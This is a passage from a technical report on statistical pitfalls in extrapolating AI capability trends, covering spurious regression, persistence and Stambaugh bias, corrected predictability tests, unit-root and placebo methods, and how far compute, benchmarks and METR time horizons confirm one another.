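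This agrees with the published theory. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, analyzed the effect of fitting a time trend to a random walk. Phillips, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend*, restate the slope's large-sample variance as 6/5 of the shock variance, divided by $T$. Their line has no intercept, but the 6/5 factor is the same with one. Canjels and Watson (1994), in *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors*, credit the 1988 paper with showing that a fitted line is 5/6 as efficient as the best estimator when deviations never fade. This matches the 6/5 factor because the best estimator is the plain average of the changes, whose variance is about $s^2/T$, or 5/6 of the fitted slope's variance.

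The fitted slope is a reasonable estimate, but its reported precision is overstated, and this is hard to see on the chart. For example, an indicator might double every six months for six years, with 12 evenly spaced models and permanent shocks that typically amount to one doubling a year. The points would typically lie about 0.6 doublings from the fitted line, and R-squared would be about 0.97. Two ordinary standard errors either side of the slope would give a doubling time between 5.4 and 6.7 months, whereas the correct standard error would give a range of 4.2 to 10.8 months.

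Testing more models from the same six years wouldn't narrow that range. With 24 models instead of 12, the reported standard error would shrink by almost a third, but the true one wouldn't change, because it depends on how many years of shocks the data cover. This matters for AI, where the number of models grows much faster than the number of years of data.

Detrending a random walk also produces false cycles. In *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, Nelson and Kang (1981) found that the residuals tend to follow a wave 0.83 times as long as the sample, or about five years for six years of data. An analyst who plots the residuals will probably see a slow stretch and a fast stretch even if average growth never changed.

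### When deviations partly fade

The factor of $\sqrt{1.5T}$ is an extreme case, because it requires every shock to be permanent. A developer's unusually strong model might bring forward a gain that competitors would have made a few months later anyway, in which case part of the deviation fades. If a share $\rho$ of each deviation survives to the next point, the usual standard error in a long series is too small by a factor of

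$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

This factor is 1.7 when half survives and 3 when 80% survives. Unlike $\sqrt{1.5T}$, it doesn't keep growing with the sample, so more data eventually helps.

A dozen points are too few to show which case applies. Phillips and Durlauf found that standard F-tests are poor at distinguishing a fixed trend from a random walk. The economist John Cochrane made the more basic point that, in a finite sample, any series whose shocks fade is practically indistinguishable from some other series whose shocks last. Canjels and Watson considered deviations from trend in economics to be normally highly persistent but not necessarily permanent. When they allowed for this in estimating the growth of income per person in 128 countries from post-war data, most countries' confidence intervals were wide. Those series covered several decades, much longer than any frontier AI series.

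The obvious remedy is to analyze changes instead of levels, which Granger and Newbold recommended for highly autocorrelated series, though not as a universal rule. This removes most false significance but doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, compared 35,099 forecasts of 18 kinds of simulated series. The average error, relative to the typical one-step change in the data, was 1.98 with untransformed data, 2.07 with changes, and 1.81 after removing a fitted line. Even for random walks, removing a line gave somewhat smaller errors than taking changes (2.31 compared with 2.51).

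The best of the strategies compared was to test each method on held-back data and use the one that performed best. The series in that comparison had 220 points, however, and a frontier series with a dozen points has very little data to hold back. A forecaster can reasonably extend a fitted line if the interval around it allows for permanent shocks.

### A predictor that shares its shocks with the outcome

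Taking changes in the outcome doesn't protect against every false relationship. Suppose an analyst uses the level of one quantity, $x$, to forecast the next change in another, $y$:

$$y_{t+1} = \alpha + \beta x_t + u_{t+1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \theta + \rho x_t + v_{t+1}.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the surprises in the outcome and the predictor. If $x$ is persistent and the two surprises tend to coincide, the estimate of $\beta$ has the bias that Boudoukh and colleagues extended to longer horizons. Economists call it **Stambaugh bias**, after Robert Stambaugh, who analysed the one-period case in 1999:

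$$E[\hat\beta] - \beta \approx -\frac{1+3\rho}{T}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{uv}}{\sigma_v^2}.$$

The bias starts in the estimate of $\rho$, which uses only $x$. Least squares measures $x$ against its sample average, which depends on the path $x$ happened to take. If $x$ drifts upwards by chance, the average falls in the middle of its range, so the early values look abnormally low and the later rise looks like a return to normal. Least squares therefore underestimates $\rho$ by about $(1+3\rho)/T$. Because surprises in $y$ accompany surprises in $x$, some of this false return to normal appears in $y as well.

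An invented example uses the gap between the best closed AI models and the best openly available ones, measured in points on a capability index. Each quarter, closed models improve by a fixed average amount plus an unpredictable surprise. Open models improve by the same average amount plus a tenth of the amount by which the gap exceeds its usual size. Nine-tenths of that excess therefore remains the next quarter, so $\rho$ is 0.9. A surprise in closed-model growth changes the gap by the same number of points, so $\sigma_{uv}/\sigma_v^2$ is 1.

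With 20 quarters of data, the bias is −3.7/20, or about −0.19. On average, the analyst would find that each extra point of gap is followed by 0.19 points less growth in closed models the next quarter. The true effect is zero, but the analyst could easily conclude that leaders relax when they are far ahead. The usual standard error would be around 0.15, so even an average sample gives an estimate more than one standard error below zero, and the estimate from a slightly unlucky sample would be statistically significant. Cutting the bias to −0.05 would take 80 quarters, or 20 years, of data.

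The bias disappears if surprises in the two series are unrelated. That is hard to arrange when both come from the same model releases.

### When the worry does not apply

Persistence casts little doubt on a trend whose drift is large compared with its shocks. Over $T$ periods, drift adds $bT$, while the shocks typically add up to $s\sqrt{T}$ in either direction, so a real trend eventually dominates. METR's time horizons doubled nearly 12 times in about six years. For a rise that large to be even a two-standard-deviation event, a random walk without drift would need a typical yearly shock of about 2.4 doublings. The underlying ability would then be as likely to fall to a fifth of its level in a year as to rise fivefold, which isn't a credible account of AI development.

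Phillips later defended some of these fits. In *Spurious Regression Unmasked* (1998), he argued that a regression can validly describe a trending series even when the variables are statistically independent, just as a sum of simple curves can trace a complicated one. On this view, a straight line through the logarithm of time horizons is a legitimate summary of the past. But the coefficients are random, as Phillips and colleagues explain, so another run of history would have produced different ones. A good description of the past doesn't show that the date, or any other predictor, will keep the same relationship with the indicator.

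Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the cause. If someone trains the same kind of model with several different amounts of compute, chosen in advance, a shock to one result doesn't carry over to the next as it does between successive years. This makes ordinary standard errors much more trustworthy. The experiment can show that more compute improves that kind of model within the range tested, but not how much compute developers will buy or how much of the historical rise in capability came from other causes.

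The remaining exception is when two wandering series really do move together. They are **cointegrated** if they share the same permanent shocks, so that some combination of them keeps returning to a fixed level. Gold prices in London and New York are a simple example. Either price can wander far, but traders close any gap between them because they can profit from it. Regressing one level on the other is a good method for cointegrated series, and Ventosa-Santaulària notes that the estimates converge on the true value unusually quickly.

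A real causal link isn't enough to make two series cointegrated. If capability depends on both compute and training methods, permanent improvements in methods would shift capability relative to compute. The gap between the two would then wander, and a regression in levels would be unreliable even though compute mattered.

Analysts also commonly make the opposite error of finding cointegration between unrelated series. Tapia Granados and Ionides (2024), in *Income, health, and spurious cointegration*, examined claims that a country's income and life expectancy are cointegrated and that rising income therefore lengthens lives. Using the same standard methods, they easily found other series that appeared cointegrated with a country's life expectancy, some from unrelated real-world data and others computer-generated. They concluded that these methods can't distinguish a causal relationship from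 a spurious one.

Ventosa-Santaulària and a co-author proved that a widely used cointegration test can give false positives for independent series that have drift or sudden changes in trend, though it tends to work for plain random walks. AI indicators have plenty of drift and may also have sudden changes in trend. A positive test on them is therefore weak evidence of a lasting relationship, unless something outside the data would pull the two series back together, as traders do with gold prices.

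## Tests for spurious predictability, and how they perform in short samples

A statistical test starts from a **null hypothesis**, usually that there is no effect, and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. The **size** of a test is how often it finds an effect when there is none, and the usual target is 5%. Its **power** is how often it detects an effect that exists. Overlap and persistence push the size of ordinary tests far above 5%, for the reasons given under "How overlapping windows create apparent long-run trends" and "How persistent indicators imitate trends and relationships". Econometricians have developed many corrections, mostly for stock returns, and the best bring the size back to about 5% in samples of 100 or more observations. AI series are much shorter, and no correction can make up for the low power of a test on a short series.

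### Standard errors for overlapping windows

In a long-horizon regression of an indicator's $h$-period change on a predictor $x_t$, the null hypothesis is that the slope is zero. Successive $h$-period changes overlap, which makes neighbouring residuals dependent, and the ordinary standard error does not account for this dependence.

The two most common corrections, by Hansen and Hodrick (1980) and Newey and West (1987), estimate this dependence from the residuals:

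1. Run the regression and save the residuals $e_t$.
2. Multiply each residual by the predictor, measured from its mean, to get $g_t = x_t e_t$.
3. For each lag $j$, calculate $\Gamma_j$, the average product of $g_t$ and $g_{t-j}$.
4. Combine these into $V = \Gamma_0 + 2\sum_j w_j \Gamma_j$, and use $\sqrt{TV}/\sum x_t^2$ as the standard error.

Hansen and Hodrick give every lag up to $h-1$ a weight of 1. Newey and West use $w_j = 1 - j/(J+1)$ up to a maximum lag $J$, which guarantees that $V$ is never negative.

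Both methods work when the sample contains many separate windows, but their standard errors are still too small when it contains few. For Newey–West, this is partly because the weights shrink at longer lags. With 12-period windows and a predictor that barely moves, the true variance is 12 times what independent residuals would give. Newey–West weights with $J = 12$ give only 8.3 times, so the standard error would be 17% too small even if the analyst knew every autocorrelation exactly.

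The other reason, which affects both methods, is that the least-squares slope makes the $g_t$ sum to exactly zero. If every lag in the sample had a weight of 1, $V$ would equal the square of that sum divided by $T$, which is also zero. A long window includes a large share of the lags, which pulls $V$ towards zero. If the weights don't shrink at longer lags, $V$ can be negative, and then the standard error can't be computed.

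Britten-Jones and colleagues used 50,000 simulated histories to test how often 95% confidence intervals contain the true slope. The windows were 12 periods long, so each history of 100 one-period changes had only about eight separate windows. The predictor was unrelated to the changes and had an autocorrelation of 0.8. Newey–West intervals contained the true slope 78% of the time and Hansen–Hodrick intervals 76%, so both methods gave false findings in more than a fifth of cases. With 250 changes and 3-period windows, the figures improved to 90% and 91%.

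Hodrick's 1992 alternative avoids estimating the overlap, because the analyst already knows its exact form. If the null hypothesis is true, each window's residual is just the sum of $h$ unpredictable one-period surprises. The sums can then move from the outcome to the predictor, as in the rearrangement shown earlier. Let $e_s$ now be the one-period change minus its average, and let $z_s = x_{s-1} + \dots + x_{s-h}$ be the sum of the last $h$ values of the predictor. The standard error is

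$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_s e_s^2 z_s^2}}{\sum_t x_t^2}.$$

This formula contains no lagged products. Because it assumes that the null hypothesis is true, it is better suited to testing whether a relationship exists than to building a confidence interval for its size.

The transformed regression of Britten-Jones and colleagues turns the same idea into something that any statistics package can run. Leaving aside the intercept, the steps are:

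1. Calculate $z_s$ as above.
2. Rescale it to $\tilde z_s = z_s \sum x_t^2 / \sum z_s^2$.
3. Regress the one-period changes on $\tilde z_s$.
4. Use the ordinary standard error from this regression.

In the simulation with eight separate windows, the 95% intervals contained the true slope 94.8% of the time.

The method did less well when a persistent variable missing from the regression drove the outcome. Its coverage fell to 82%, compared with 77% for Newey–West on the overlapping data. AI indicators probably resemble this case, since capability depends on many slow-moving inputs and a regression usually includes only one or two.

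The correction can make a statistically significant result insignificant. Britten-Jones and colleagues tested whether countries whose stock markets had outperformed over a decade tended to underperform over the next one. Each observation needed 20 years of data, and the sample covered about 25. The t-statistic was −7.3 with Newey–West standard errors and −0.5 with the transformed regression.

*Inference in Long-Horizon Regressions*, by Hjalmarsson, derived an even simpler correction, dividing the ordinary t-statistic by $\sqrt h$. If the predictor barely changes, the $h$-period slope is about $h$ times the one-period slope, and its true standard error grows by the same factor. The ordinary formula calculates the standard error from the spread of the residuals, which grows only with $\sqrt h$, so the t-statistic is too large by a factor of $\sqrt h$.

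In simulations with 100 observations and a random-walk predictor, one-sided 5% tests corrected by dividing the test statistic by $\sqrt h$ rejected a true null hypothesis 4% to 6% of the time at every horizon $h$ from 1 to 25 periods. When the predictor's autocorrelation was 0.9, the correction was too strong, and the rejection rate fell to 1% at 25 periods.

*Taking Stock of Long-Horizon Predictability Tests* (Kostakis, Magdalinos and Stamatogiannis, 2022) compared most of these methods on the same simulated data. The table gives the share of 10,000 simulated histories that produced a false finding, where the target rate is 5%. Each history has 1,000 observations, and the predictor is a random walk. "Shared shocks" means that surprises in the predictor and the outcome have a correlation of −0.99.

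| Test | One period, unrelated shocks | 100 periods, unrelated shocks | 100 periods, shared shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | 5% | 85% | 96% |
| Newey–West | 5% | 25% | 68% |
| Hansen–Hodrick | 5% | 25% | 64% |
| Hodrick (1992) | 5% | 8% | 34% |
| t-statistic divided by $\sqrt h$ | 5% | 5% | 37% |
| Hjalmarsson's Bonferroni test | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| IVX-Wald | 5% | 4% | 4% |

The commonly used Newey–West correction fails badly here even though the sample holds ten separate windows.

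### Tests that allow for shared shocks

Correcting for overlap does not reduce Stambaugh bias, which arises when shocks to a persistent predictor are correlated with shocks to the outcome. With a correlation of −0.99, the ordinary t-test gave false positives 31% of the time even at a one-period horizon, where observations don't overlap.

Hjalmarsson's Bonferroni test deals with this by adding the predictor's unexpected changes over the window to the regression, which removes the part of the outcome that moves with them. Calculating those changes requires the predictor's autocorrelation $\rho$, which is hard to estimate precisely from a short sample. The analyst therefore builds a confidence interval for $\rho$, runs the test at every value in it, and keeps the least favourable result. With 100 observations, a random-walk predictor and a correlation of −0.95, this cut the rate of false findings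 from 42% to 7% at one period and from 44% to 2% at 20 periods.

The IVX-Wald test of Kostakis and colleagues handles several predictors at once and doesn't require an estimate of $\rho$. Its null hypothesis is that the chosen slopes are zero. For one predictor and $n$ observations, the steps are:

1. Starting from zero, build a new series $z_t = (1 - n^{-0.95})\,z_{t-1} + (x_t - x_{t-1})$.
2. Estimate the one-period slope, with the sums of $d$ and $x$ measured from their averages:

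$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_t z_t\,(d_{t+1} + \dots + d_{t+h})}{\sum_t z_t\,(x_t + \dots + x_{t+h-1})}.$$

3. Square $\hat\beta$, divide by its estimated variance, and reject the null if the result exceeds 3.84.

The new series is a copy of the predictor in which old shocks slowly fade. With 1,000 observations, it keeps 99.86% of its value each period. Because the analyst sets this rate, the test works whether the predictor's own shocks fade or last. The test's false-positive rate stayed between 3.6% and 5.7% in every single-predictor simulation in the main comparison, though it reached 10.5% in one case with two predictors.

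In US stock data from 1927 to 2017, the dividend–price ratio appeared to predict five-year returns, with a Newey–West t-statistic of 3.4. The IVX-Wald statistic was 2.6, below its threshold of 3.84. Adding a short-term interest rate as a second predictor, using data starting in 1952, gave a Newey–West test statistic of 93 and an IVX-Wald statistic of 1.5. The threshold for both was 6.0.

Once a test's false-positive rate is correct, longer windows reduce its power. Kostakis and colleagues found this for Hodrick's test, the Bonferroni test and IVX-Wald, in samples of 1,000 and 100. Hjalmarsson showed that, in large samples, power depends on the length of the sample relative to the window, so more frequent readings over the same period add almost no power. Power also levels off below 100% however strong the effect is, because nobody knows at the start of a window how the predictor will move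 during it.

Two papers from 2025 aim at further complications. Ibragimov, Kim and Skrobotov (2025), in *Robust Cauchy-Based Methods for Predictive Regressions*, address series with extreme values or with long calm and turbulent spells, which can also distort IVX tests. They use the Cauchy estimator, which replaces the predictor with its sign. The null is again a slope of zero, and one version of the test works as follows:

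1. Multiply each outcome by +1 if the predictor was zero or positive one period earlier, and by −1 if it was negative.
2. Split the series into $q$ consecutive groups of equal length.
3. In each group, add up the products and divide by the square root of the group's length to get $\gamma_j$.
4. Calculate $t = \sqrt q\,\bar\gamma/s_\gamma$, where $\bar\gamma$ and $s_\gamma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $\gamma_j$, and compare it with a t-distribution with $q-1$ degrees of freedom.

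The basic version has no intercept, which is a serious problem for AI data. The logarithm of training compute is always positive, so the test would multiply every outcome by +1, and steady capability growth alone would produce a significant result. Ibragimov and colleagues show how to allow for an intercept by taking differences first, but this reduces the test's power. The grouped test may also fail to detect a real effect of a predictor that is close to a random walk, even with unlimited data.

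*Serial-Dependence and Persistence Robust Inference in Predictive Regressions* (Pitarakis, 2025) handles persistent predictors by adding randomness to the test statistic. The analyst fits the regression with and without the predictor and squares both sets of residuals. A biased coin flip then assigns each squared residual from the regression without the predictor to one of two groups. The test takes the average of the two group means, subtracts the mean squared residual from the regression with the predictor, divides by a standard error, and squares the result. If the predictor has no effect, noise from the coin flips dominates the statistic, so in large samples the statistic follows a standard chi-squared distribution however persistent the predictor is.

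Two analysts with the same data could reach different verdicts because their coin tosses differ. Pitarakis proposes adding up the statistics from many independent coin sequences to raise power, which should also make the verdict depend less on the particular tosses. This approach still relies on large-sample theory, as does the Cauchy test.

### Whether shocks fade

The right standard error for a trend depends on whether the series follows a fixed trend or a random walk. Two well-known tests check for this, one with a random walk as its null hypothesis and the other with a fixed trend.

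The **Dickey–Fuller test** has a random walk as its null hypothesis. Because a random walk is said to have a "unit root", economists call this a unit-root test. The analyst regresses each change on the date and the previous level:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = a + bt + \varphi y_{t-1} + e_t.$$

In a series with a fixed trend, a value above the trend line tends to be followed by slower growth, so $\varphi$ is negative. In a random walk, $\varphi$ is zero. The t-statistic on $\varphi$ tends to be negative even for a random walk, so the test uses special critical values. With 25 points and a trend term, the 5% critical value is about −3.6. Analysts often add lagged changes to the regression to absorb short-run autocorrelation.

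The **KPSS test**, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, has a fixed trend as its null. The analyst fits a line, calculates the running total $S_t$ of the residuals, and forms

$$\text{KPSS} = \frac{\sum_t S_t^2}{T^2\,V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the residuals, adjusted for autocorrelation. The running totals stay small if deviations fade and become large if they last. A value above 0.146 rejects a fixed trend at the 5% level.

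These tests can reveal little about the five invented models from the first section, which have horizons of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 7 doublings. Without lagged changes or an autocorrelation adjustment, the Dickey–Fuller statistic is −2.9, which doesn't reject a random walk, and the KPSS statistic is 0.06, which doesn't reject a fixed trend. An analyst who ran only one test and treated "not rejected" as "true" would conclude that the horizons follow a random walk if that test was Dickey–Fuller, or a fixed trend if it was KPSS.

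Longer series can be just as ambiguous. Hjalmarsson used a more powerful variant of the Dickey–Fuller test to calculate a 95% confidence interval for $\rho$ from 51 annual readings of the US short-term interest rate. The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.01. A shock loses half its size in under two years if $\rho$ is 0.65, but never fades if $\rho$ is 1.

The width of such an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the number of readings. An equally ambiguous result from 20 readings would give an interval of about 0.13 to 1.04, and allowing for a trend would widen it. Under the preceding section's formulas, the standard error of a 20-point trend would need to be multiplied by 1.1 at the lower end of this interval and by more than 5 for a random walk.

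The **Engle–Granger test** applies the same method to cointegration. Its null hypothesis is that two series are not cointegrated:

1. Regress one series on the other in levels.
2. Run a Dickey–Fuller test on the residuals.
3. Compare the result with stricter critical values, about −3.3 instead of −2.9 in large samples with no trend, because least squares chooses the combination of the two series that varies least.

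If the residuals keep returning to a fixed level, the test rejects the null of no cointegration. It distinguishes deviations that fade slowly from those that never fade as poorly as the Dickey–Fuller test does, so it often misses real cointegration in short samples. Given the false positives described in the preceding section, neither result is much evidence about whether two short AI series are cointegrated.

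### Testing growth without settling the question

Some trend tests are valid whether or not shocks fade. Their null hypothesis is that the growth rate $b$ equals a chosen value, usually zero.

Vogelsang's 1998 test fits the trend to running totals of the series and shrinks the resulting t-statistic:

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt T}\,e^{-cJ}.$$

Here $J$ measures how much the fit to the original series improves when the analyst adds several higher powers of the date. These extra terms fit the wandering of a random walk well, so $J$ is large and the statistic shrinks. With a fixed trend, $J$ is close to zero in a long series. Vogelsang chose the constant $c$ so that one critical value works for both cases. But a dozen points are too few for a regression with many powers of the date, so $J$ would be unreliable for most frontier series.

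Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor proposed a weighted average in 2007:

$$z = (1-\lambda)\,z_0 + \lambda z_1, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\kappa (U/S)^2}.$$

The statistic $z_0$ comes from a regression in levels and is valid for a fixed trend, while $z_1$ comes from the average change and is valid for a random walk. $U$ is a Dickey–Fuller-type statistic, $S$ is a KPSS statistic and $\kappa$ is a small constant. In a long series, the weight $\lambda$ approaches 0 for a fixed trend and 1 for a random walk, and $z$ follows a normal distribution in both cases.

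In a short series, $U$ and $S$ are noisy, so $\lambda$ is too. Checking both ends of the range is simpler. For the five invented models, the levels regression gives a t-statistic of 11. The changes are 2, 1, 3 and 1 doublings. Their average is 1.75 with a standard error of 0.48, which gives a t-statistic of 3.7. With four changes, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.2, so the growth is significant under either assumption.

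Testing the growth rate against a null hypothesis of one doubling a year gives a t-statistic of about 5 in levels but only 1.6 in changes. If shocks are permanent, the data can't rule out a doubling time of 12 months, although the fitted line gives 6.7 months.

### Placebo series

Published tests rarely match an AI analyst's full procedure, which may include picking record-setting models from irregular releases, trying several start dates and comparing three benchmarks. A placebo simulation runs that whole procedure on artificial data to measure its false-positive rate. The analyst sets the null hypothesis by choosing how to generate the data.

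1. Write the analysis as a procedure that a computer can repeat, including every choice made after seeing the data.
2. Record the number of models, their release dates, the average growth rate, the size of the shocks and the measurement error.
3. Generate artificial series with these features but without the claimed effect. For a random walk with drift, the change over a gap of $g$ years is $bg + s\sqrt g\,\varepsilon$, where $s$ is the typical yearly shock and $\varepsilon$ is a random draw with variance 1. For a fixed trend, a share $\rho^g$ of each deviation survives the gap.
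4. Run the full procedure on each artificial series.
5. Count how often it finds a result at least as strong as the real one.
6. Repeat with other plausible levels of persistence, up to a full random walk, and report the highest false-positive rate.

Granger and Newbold's experiment with 100 pairs of random walks was essentially a placebo test of ordinary regression. Modern computers make it easy to run many more placebos, and with 2,000 of them, the typical error in estimating a 5% rate is half a percentage point.

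Very small cases can be worked out by hand. Suppose someone claims that growth among the five invented models sped up, from three doublings over the first two steps to four over the last two. If average growth is constant and shocks are permanent and independent, the four changes were equally likely to come in any order. There are six ways to choose which two come last, with totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 doublings. Three of the six totals are at least 4, so an apparent acceleration at least this large would occur half the time.

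By the same count, four changes can never give a result significant at the 5% level, because they allow only six arrangements, and even the most extreme has a probability of 1 in 6. Six changes allow 20 arrangements, so the lowest possible probability is 1 in 20, or exactly 5%.

Step 6 is necessary because least squares underestimates persistence in short samples, as the preceding section explained. Placebo series built with the estimated persistence would drift too little and make the real result look more unusual than it is.

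The method can also measure power. The analyst adds an effect of the claimed size to the artificial data and counts how often the procedure detects it. If it does so only 20% of the time, a null result on the real data is weak evidence against the effect.

Placebo results depend on the model that generates the placebo series. If real progress comes in rare large jumps and the placebos use small, normally distributed shocks, the estimated false-positive rate will be wrong. An analyst can test several models, but a dozen data points are too few to show which is right.

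### The block bootstrap

A block bootstrap uses pieces of the real data instead of a model. To test whether two indicators are related:

1. Convert both series to changes, because shuffled pieces of a rising series would not join up.
2. Cut each series into overlapping blocks of $L$ consecutive changes.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them until the new series is as long as the original. Draw separately for the two indicators so that any link between them disappears.
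4. Run the analysis on the new pair, repeat thousands of times, and count how often the result is at least as strong as the real one.

To compute a confidence interval, the analyst instead draws the same dates for both indicators, which preserves the link between them. Kwa and colleagues' bootstrap resampled tasks and attempts rather than dates.

The blocks retain the actual distribution of the shocks, including any large jumps, and the dependence within each block. Dependence between blocks is lost, so each block must be longer than the typical swing in the data and the series must contain many blocks, but twenty readings are too few to meet both conditions.

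For example, if 80% of each deviation carries over to the next reading, the true variance of a 20-point average is 7.0 times what it would be with independent readings. Blocks of five readings capture only part of this dependence, giving a factor of 3.6. The standard error would therefore be about 28% too small, even without other small-sample problems.

Placebos usually work better for frontier AI series because they can include swings as long as the sample and handle irregular gaps directly. The block bootstrap is better suited to monthly incident counts or prices with a hundred or more readings. If both methods are feasible but give different results, the placebos probably use a wrong model or the blocks are too short.

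### What 15 to 30 models allow

Most of the tests above assume evenly spaced readings, but AI models are released at irregular intervals. Averaging them by quarter leaves some quarters empty and combines several releases in others. Treating the series as a random walk in continuous time avoids both problems. The best estimate of the growth rate is then the total rise divided by the total time, and its standard error is $s$, the standard deviation of the change over one year, divided by the square root of the number of years. Models released between the first and last only help to estimate $s$, unless measurement error is large.

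A frontier series includes only record-setting models, so it never falls. The Dickey–Fuller and KPSS tests assume that shocks go both ways, so their published critical values don't strictly apply. A placebo can account for this by simulating all the models and then keeping only the records. Selecting records also shortens the series. The 11 record-setters in METR's January 2026 estimates give only ten changes.

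With only 15 to 30 models, a unit-root test will usually fail to reject a random walk whether or not the series is one. Neither that result nor a KPSS test's failure to reject a fixed trend shows which process produced the data. A forecaster should therefore calculate the prediction interval under both a random walk and a fixed trend. If a conclusion holds only under a fixed trend, the data don't establish it.

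Tests of whether one indicator predicts another have a similar limit. Fifteen models give 14 changes from one model to the next. By a standard approximation, a test at the 5% level on 14 independent pairs has 80% power only if the true correlation is at least about 0.7. With 30 models, the correlation needed falls to about 0.5. Measurement error weakens observed correlations, so even a strong link could easily go undetected.

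The minimums below are rough judgements based on these calculations and on the shortest samples in the published simulations. Even when a series meets a minimum, the test can have too little power to detect a modest effect.

| Claim | Suitable test | Minimum data |
|---|---|---|
| The indicator grows | Average change with its standard error, or Harvey–Leybourne–Taylor | About 10 models, if the total rise is much larger than the shocks |
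| It grows at a particular rate | The same tests, with that rate as the null | About 16 years for a margin of ±25%, if growth is two doublings a year and a typical yearly shock is one |
| Shocks to it fade, or last | Dickey–Fuller and KPSS together | Well over 100 evenly spaced readings |
| It predicts another indicator's next change | Regression of changes on changes, checked with placebos | About 30 pairs for a correlation of 0.5 |
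| It predicts another indicator over long windows | Transformed regression or IVX-Wald, checked with placebos | About 100 readings and eight separate windows |
| Two indicators share a long-run path | Engle–Granger, checked with placebos | Over 100 readings, and a mechanism that would pull the two together |
| Growth has changed | Break test, checked with placebos (see "Has capability growth sped up? Evidence from break tests") | Six changes for 5% significance to be possible, and many more for useful power |
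| It will cross a threshold by a given date | Comparison of past forecasts with outcomes (see "What forecast records show, and when the artefacts matter") | Several forecasts whose dates have passed |

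## Do compute, benchmarks and time horizons confirm one another?

Training compute, benchmark scores and time horizons have all risen steeply, and forecasters often treat this agreement as evidence in itself. Sarma and colleagues count the ability to compare several independent trend lines among the strengths of trend extrapolation, and argue that confidence should rise when the lines converge and fall when they diverge.

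This works only if the indicators make different mistakes. Suppose that $k$ indicators each measure the growth of capability with errors of the same typical size, and that any two errors have a correlation of $r$. Averaging the indicators is then as informative as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

indicators with unrelated errors. Three indicators count as three if $r$ is zero, but as only 1.2 if $r$ is 0.8.

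We can't infer $r$ from the correlation between the indicators themselves, because any two series that rise over time will correlate (see "How persistent indicators imitate trends and relationships"). To judge how strong the evidence from their agreement is, we need to know what they share besides rising over time.

### Shared tests and shared errors

Training compute is a count of operations, so errors in estimating it should have little to do with errors in test scores. Benchmarks and time horizons are much more alike. Both use problems with checkable answers, developers train their models to solve such problems, and many of the same models appear in both datasets.

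*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the ECI and METR's time horizons could share a distortion. Designers want benchmarks that distinguish between current models, so the tests change as models do. Benchmarks released since 2024 lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the newer "reasoning" models. They are also about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, so the same gain in capability raises the score more.

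The ECI's method allows benchmarks to differ in steepness but assumes that they all follow the same S-shaped curve once shifted and stretched. If that assumption is wrong, a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of progress. METR uses nearly the same formula, with the logarithm of task length in place of benchmark difficulty, and its suite also runs from very short tasks to long, multi-step ones. The acceleration that both indices show in 2024 might therefore come from the same artefact (see "Has capability growth sped up? Evidence from break tests").

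The essay calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. Such a distortion would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others without changing the order of the models, so it could make steady growth look uneven but couldn't create growth where there was none.

In the most direct comparison of the two indices, Ho and colleagues found a close linear fit between capability scores and log time horizons (an R-squared of 0.85). They fitted the line on a random sample of about 60% of the models METR had evaluated and checked it on the rest. But with a random split, the held-out models come from the same years as the fitted ones, so any steadily rising quantity could pass the test. Fitting the line on older models and predicting the horizons of newer ones would be a harder test.

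Individual benchmarks agree with the horizons less well. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 had at least five models in common with METR's data, and their median R-squared was 0.62. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had a negative R-squared, which means it predicted the horizons worse than their average would have. This is odd because METR's tasks are mostly about software, but with so few shared models it could easily be noise.

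The ECI is also not an independent check on how fast horizons grow, because the 4.1-month doubling time implied by Ho and colleagues' results relies on a slope fitted to METR's horizons. If the capability score rises steadily, the implied growth rate will be close to the horizons' own growth rate over the same models, whatever the score measures.

### Few models have both measurements

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast capability milestones but concluded that the public data couldn't support such forecasts. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026, including 27 closed systems and 35 open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The table shows how many have a training compute estimate and how many have a METR time horizon.

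| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 27 | 35 |
| Training compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both, and they aren't a random selection. No closed system from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate, so the overlap leaves out the newest frontier models. Costa warns against treating the missing values as random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open.

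A smooth line through seven points is weak evidence that compute drives time horizons. Seven systems give only six changes from one system to the next, and even if those changes were independent, the correlation between changes in compute and changes in time horizon would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

Running METR's tasks on open-weight models with known compute would fill much of this gap. Costa proposes testing a fixed panel of open-weight models repeatedly. The gap is specific to time horizons, since Ho and colleagues were able to compare compute with their capability score for several families of open-weight models.

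Costa also counted the sources of the 71 quantitative results in the audit and found that 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. The squared shares of the sources sum to 0.542. Dividing 1 by this sum gives 1.85, which means the results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources, although 16 sources appear in the data. A flaw in METR's tasks or in its timing of human workers could affect all 52 results.

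The 52 results appear to be two readings for each of 26 systems, one at a 50% success rate and one at 80%. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%, which is still a heavy dependence on one organisation.

The third part of the audit concerns what happens when a test changes. METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, and Costa compared the seven systems with horizons on both versions by fitting

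$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 h_{\text{old}}.$$

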